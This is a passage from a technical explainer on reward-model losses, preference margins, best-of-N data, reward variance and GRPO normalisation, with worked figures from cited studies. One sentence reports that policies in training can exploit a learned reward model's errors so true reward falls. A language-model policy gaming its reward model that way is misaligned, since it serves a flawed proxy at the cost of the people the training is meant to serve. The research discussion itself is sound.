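| 3 | 0 | 4 | 0.05 |

With m = 1, the loss penalizes a gap of 3 as much as a gap of −1, even though a gap of 3 puts the pair in the right order. If everyone agrees on every label, the best gap between a good answer and a dangerous one is the same as between a good answer and a slightly clumsy one. This may be why the loss did worse than the hinge loss on chat. It is more sensible on contested pairs, where the best gap grows with agreement. If a share p of annotators prefers response A, the best gap is (2p − 1)m, which is 0.1 at 55% agreement and 0.9 at 95% when m = 1. Under the hinge loss, the best gap is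 1 in both cases.

The squared error makes more sense with computed margins. For the judge's three margins of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 in the earlier example, the best gap is their average, 0.3. But the developer then has to trust the margin as an upper limit on the gap, as well as a lower one.

Regression on ratings takes this idea further. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared it with Bradley-Terry training on the same HelpSteer2 responses, using many base models. Regression did much better, whereas earlier work had found the two methods about equal for models with around 70 billion parameters. The comparison is slightly uneven because the preference version of the dataset leaves out pairs that annotators could not tell apart.

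Cross-entropy did worst, probably because it is the only one of the eight losses that depends on the absolute level of the scores and not just the gap between them. Suppose the two responses to one prompt score 3 and 1, and the two responses to another prompt score −1 and −3. Both gaps are 2, so the logistic loss is 0.13 for each pair. The cross-entropy is 1.36 for each, because the worse response in the first pair is above zero and the better response in the second is below it. Training with cross-entropy requires one threshold that separates good from bad responses for all prompts, although the labels only compare responses to the same prompt. Such a threshold seems to be easier to learn for safety, where cross-entropy scored 94.0, than for ordinary chat.

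### What recent reward models use

Newer work mostly compares variants of the logistic loss. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry version the canonical implementation of a reward model, and *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default objective for pairwise preference data. Meta had dropped the margin term from its reward model loss by Llama 3.

Developers who use preference strength may prefer to weight the loss by it rather than add a margin. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trained its 70-billion-parameter reward models with the multiplicative loss, citing HelpSteer2-Preference's results. In experiments by Afsharrad and colleagues, the multiplicative loss's advantage did not extend to RM-Bench.

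### Wider gaps in the true scores

Some recent papers find that larger margins make preferences easier to learn. In these papers, "margin" means the gap between the true scores that generate the labels, which is a different quantity from the m in a loss.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the effect of true gaps on synthetic data. They gave each of 16 items a true score between −1 and 1 for every context (the counterpart of a prompt), and generated comparisons that followed the Bradley-Terry model. In a second version, they replaced each score with

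−1 + 2 · rank/16

where the worst item has rank 1 and the best has rank 16. The order stayed the same, but neighbouring items were now always 0.125 apart, while some of the original scores could have been almost equal.

The network learned the order more accurately from the evenly spaced scores, but this advantage shrank as the number of comparisons grew. The advantage was greatest on the 10% and 30% of pairs with the smallest original gaps.

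Their explanation starts from the fact that a learned gap has the right sign whenever its error is smaller than the true gap, so wider true gaps allow more error. Wider gaps also make the labels more consistent. With a true gap of 0.01, the better item wins 50.25% of comparisons, and it takes about 40,000 comparisons of that pair alone for the better item's expected lead over an even split to equal one standard error. With a gap of 0.125, the better item wins 53.1% of comparisons, and it takes about 256.

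Raising m in the loss has neither effect. The network in this experiment was trained with the plain logistic loss, which has no m, and the two versions differed only in their data. If 51 of 100 annotators prefer A, a larger margin does not change the other 49 labels. In the hinge loss, doubling a fixed m doubles both each gap and its error.

The same paper shows that wide learned gaps don't guarantee accuracy either. The researchers trained a separate linear layer on top of a frozen Llama model for each of four datasets, using 10,000 pairs from each, then tested all four versions on UltraFeedback prompts. Training on HH gave an average gap of 10.8 and an accuracy of 74.0%. Training on SHP, a dataset of preferences from Reddit, gave a smaller average gap of 8.8 but a higher accuracy of 78.4%.

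They attributed SHP's advantage to *connectivity*, a measure of how well the training comparisons cover the ones in the test. Two networks may have almost the same score gaps on every training pair but very different gaps on the test pairs, in which case the training data cannot show which network is right. Each possible pair of networks has a ratio, which is the average squared difference between their gaps on the training pairs divided by the same average on the test pairs. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio. It was more than four times as high for SHP as for HH.

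### Best-of-N targets

A developer can change how responses are selected for the pairs to widen the gaps that the data imply. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses a common procedure in which a judge picks the best of N sampled responses and the developer pairs it with a rejected one.

In the simplest version, the rejected response is a separate random sample from the same source. The data then follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the logistic loss has its minimum when each response's score is

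log[P(chosen) / P(rejected)]

plus a constant for the prompt. Here P(chosen) is the probability that the response is the best of N, and P(rejected) is the probability of sampling it once. Let F be the share of sampled responses that are no better than a given one. If every individual response is rare, the target gap between responses with shares F and F′ is approximately

(N − 1) · log(F / F′)

Take a response at the 90th percentile of quality and one at the 50th:

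| N | Target gap | Share of their comparisons won by the better response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 64% |
| 4 | 1.76 | 85% |
| 8 | 4.11 | 98% |

The target gap grows roughly in proportion to N because the median response is less and less likely to be the best of the group. The responses themselves are no better or worse than before. (Their paper also covers choosing the rejected response from the same group of N. The chosen response is then always the better one, so without limits on the scores the loss has no finite minimum.)

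Larger groups have a drawback: almost all comparisons involve a response near the top, so connectivity falls and the network is trained on few comparisons between middling responses. On synthetic data, a large N gave higher accuracy when there were few pairs, but N = 2 did at least as well from 8,192 pairs upwards and beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points with 131,072 pairs.

On real UltraFeedback prompts, with responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, large groups again helped most when pairs were scarce. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 was as accurate as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The first needs a quarter as many preference labels but twice as many generated responses (32,768 instead of 16,384). Training with small groups never became more accurate than training with large ones in this test.

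The gap between two responses also depends on how many others fall between them in quality. In a safety test with N = 4, oversampling low-scoring responses improved accuracy, and oversampling high-scoring ones reduced it. Pukdee and colleagues had predicted this because mediocre responses fall between harmful and acceptable ones and so widen the gap between the two.

All of these models were trained with the plain logistic loss. The experiments show the effect of changing which responses are compared in the data, and a larger m does not change those comparisons.

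### The spread of scores in policy training

RewardBench counts how many pairs a model puts in the right order, so the *Skywork-Reward* comparison could not detect a difference in the distances between scores. Those distances matter in reinforcement learning. Suppose a language model can give only two responses, A with probability p and B otherwise, and let D be A's lead in score. The derivative of the expected reward with respect to the log odds of A is

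p(1 − p) · D

If the policy (the language model in training) chooses between responses A and B and picks A with probability p = 0.5, the gradient of its expected reward with respect to the logit for A is 0.25 for a reward gap of 1 and 0.025 for a gap of 0.1. Both reward models score A above B, but the policy initially learns ten times more slowly with the second.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a general version of this. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores of responses that the policy samples for a prompt, which equals half the average squared gap between two such responses. If V is the average reward variance over the training prompts at the start, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a set amount is at least

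constant / V^(1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies both to the reward used in training and to the true reward, however accurate the reward model is. Its constant depends on the size of the improvement, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the length of responses and the network. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

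A second theorem shows that an accurate reward model does not guarantee fast training. It applies to a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response. Training can be arbitrarily slow even if the reward model orders every pair correctly, because it may give nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to produce. A reward model that gets almost every pair wrong can still make training fast if it scores one very good response much higher than the rest.

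Razin and colleagues then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. They relabelled UltraFeedback pairs with ArmoRM, an existing reward model that served as the true reward. They trained five of the reward models on different mixtures of these pairs and pairs of the policy's own responses. For a sixth, they compressed ArmoRM's scores but kept them in the same order. They put all the rewards on a common scale before measuring the variance.

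| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's responses | Accuracy, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

Training on the squeezed scores raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on the less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model could even raise the true reward more than training on ArmoRM itself. With longer training, this advantage disappeared, and the true reward could start to fall as the policy exploited the learned models' errors.

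After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy. These figures seem to rest on only six reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation should not be taken as a general rule. The researchers also stressed that accurate models are usually harder to exploit.

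Other work supports the link between variance and progress. *MMR1* (2025) proves, for a basic policy gradient method, that the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to its reward variance. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three types of reward model chose similarly good responses in best-of-N sampling, but when policies were trained on them by reinforcement learning, two of the three quickly led to worse responses. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so it would not have revealed this difference.

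None of these experiments varied m. They show only that two reward models with similar pair accuracy can differ in how well they train a policy, so a margin could matter even when it leaves accuracy unchanged. It is less clear whether a margin would help. Extra separation between the rewards of two responses speeds up learning when the responses differ in quality, but when they are equally good it rewards the policy for favouring one because of its style or length.

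### What normalisation removes

Multiplying all scores by c multiplies the reward variance by c², so a developer could seem to improve a reward model just by rescaling its scores. Razin and colleagues therefore put the rewards on a common scale. If one model's score gaps on two prompts are 1 and 4 and another's are 2 and 8, dividing each model's scores by their overall standard deviation makes the gaps identical. After this step, a fixed m in the hinge loss makes little difference apart from its effects on training.

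The effect of graded or computed margins can remain after normalisation, because these margins change the ratios between score gaps. The squeezed version of ArmoRM still had less than half the variance of the original after normalisation, because the relative distances between its scores were different.

Some reinforcement learning algorithms normalise separately for each prompt. GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, samples a group of responses to a prompt and, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) describes, computes for each one

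(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training encourages or discourages that response. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the standard deviation is zero, and standard implementations set every advantage to zero.

| Scores in the group | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 0, 5, 10 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 0, 0.05, 0.1 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 0, 1, 10 | −0.82, −0.59, 1.41 |

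The first two groups produce the same advantages, although the gaps in one are a hundred times larger. Margins that give clear-cut prompts wider gaps than close ones therefore lose that effect here, and a group of near-ties can push the policy as hard as a group with obvious winners. Unlike unnormalised rewards, normalised ones also don't require multiplying m and β together. The theorem of Razin and colleagues doesn't directly cover this case because it describes training without the division.

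The third group shows that the relative spacing of the scores still affects the advantages. Moving the middle response's score closer to the worst one changes its advantage from zero to −0.59, so training discourages that response. With only two responses in a group, the spacing has no effect, because the advantages are always 1 and −1 unless the scores tie.

To see what a margin changed, a developer can score the same sampled responses with the reward models trained with and without it, apply the normalisation that policy training will use, and compare the scores for each prompt. If the normalised scores match, policy training will produce the same policy with either model, even if their raw score gaps differ.
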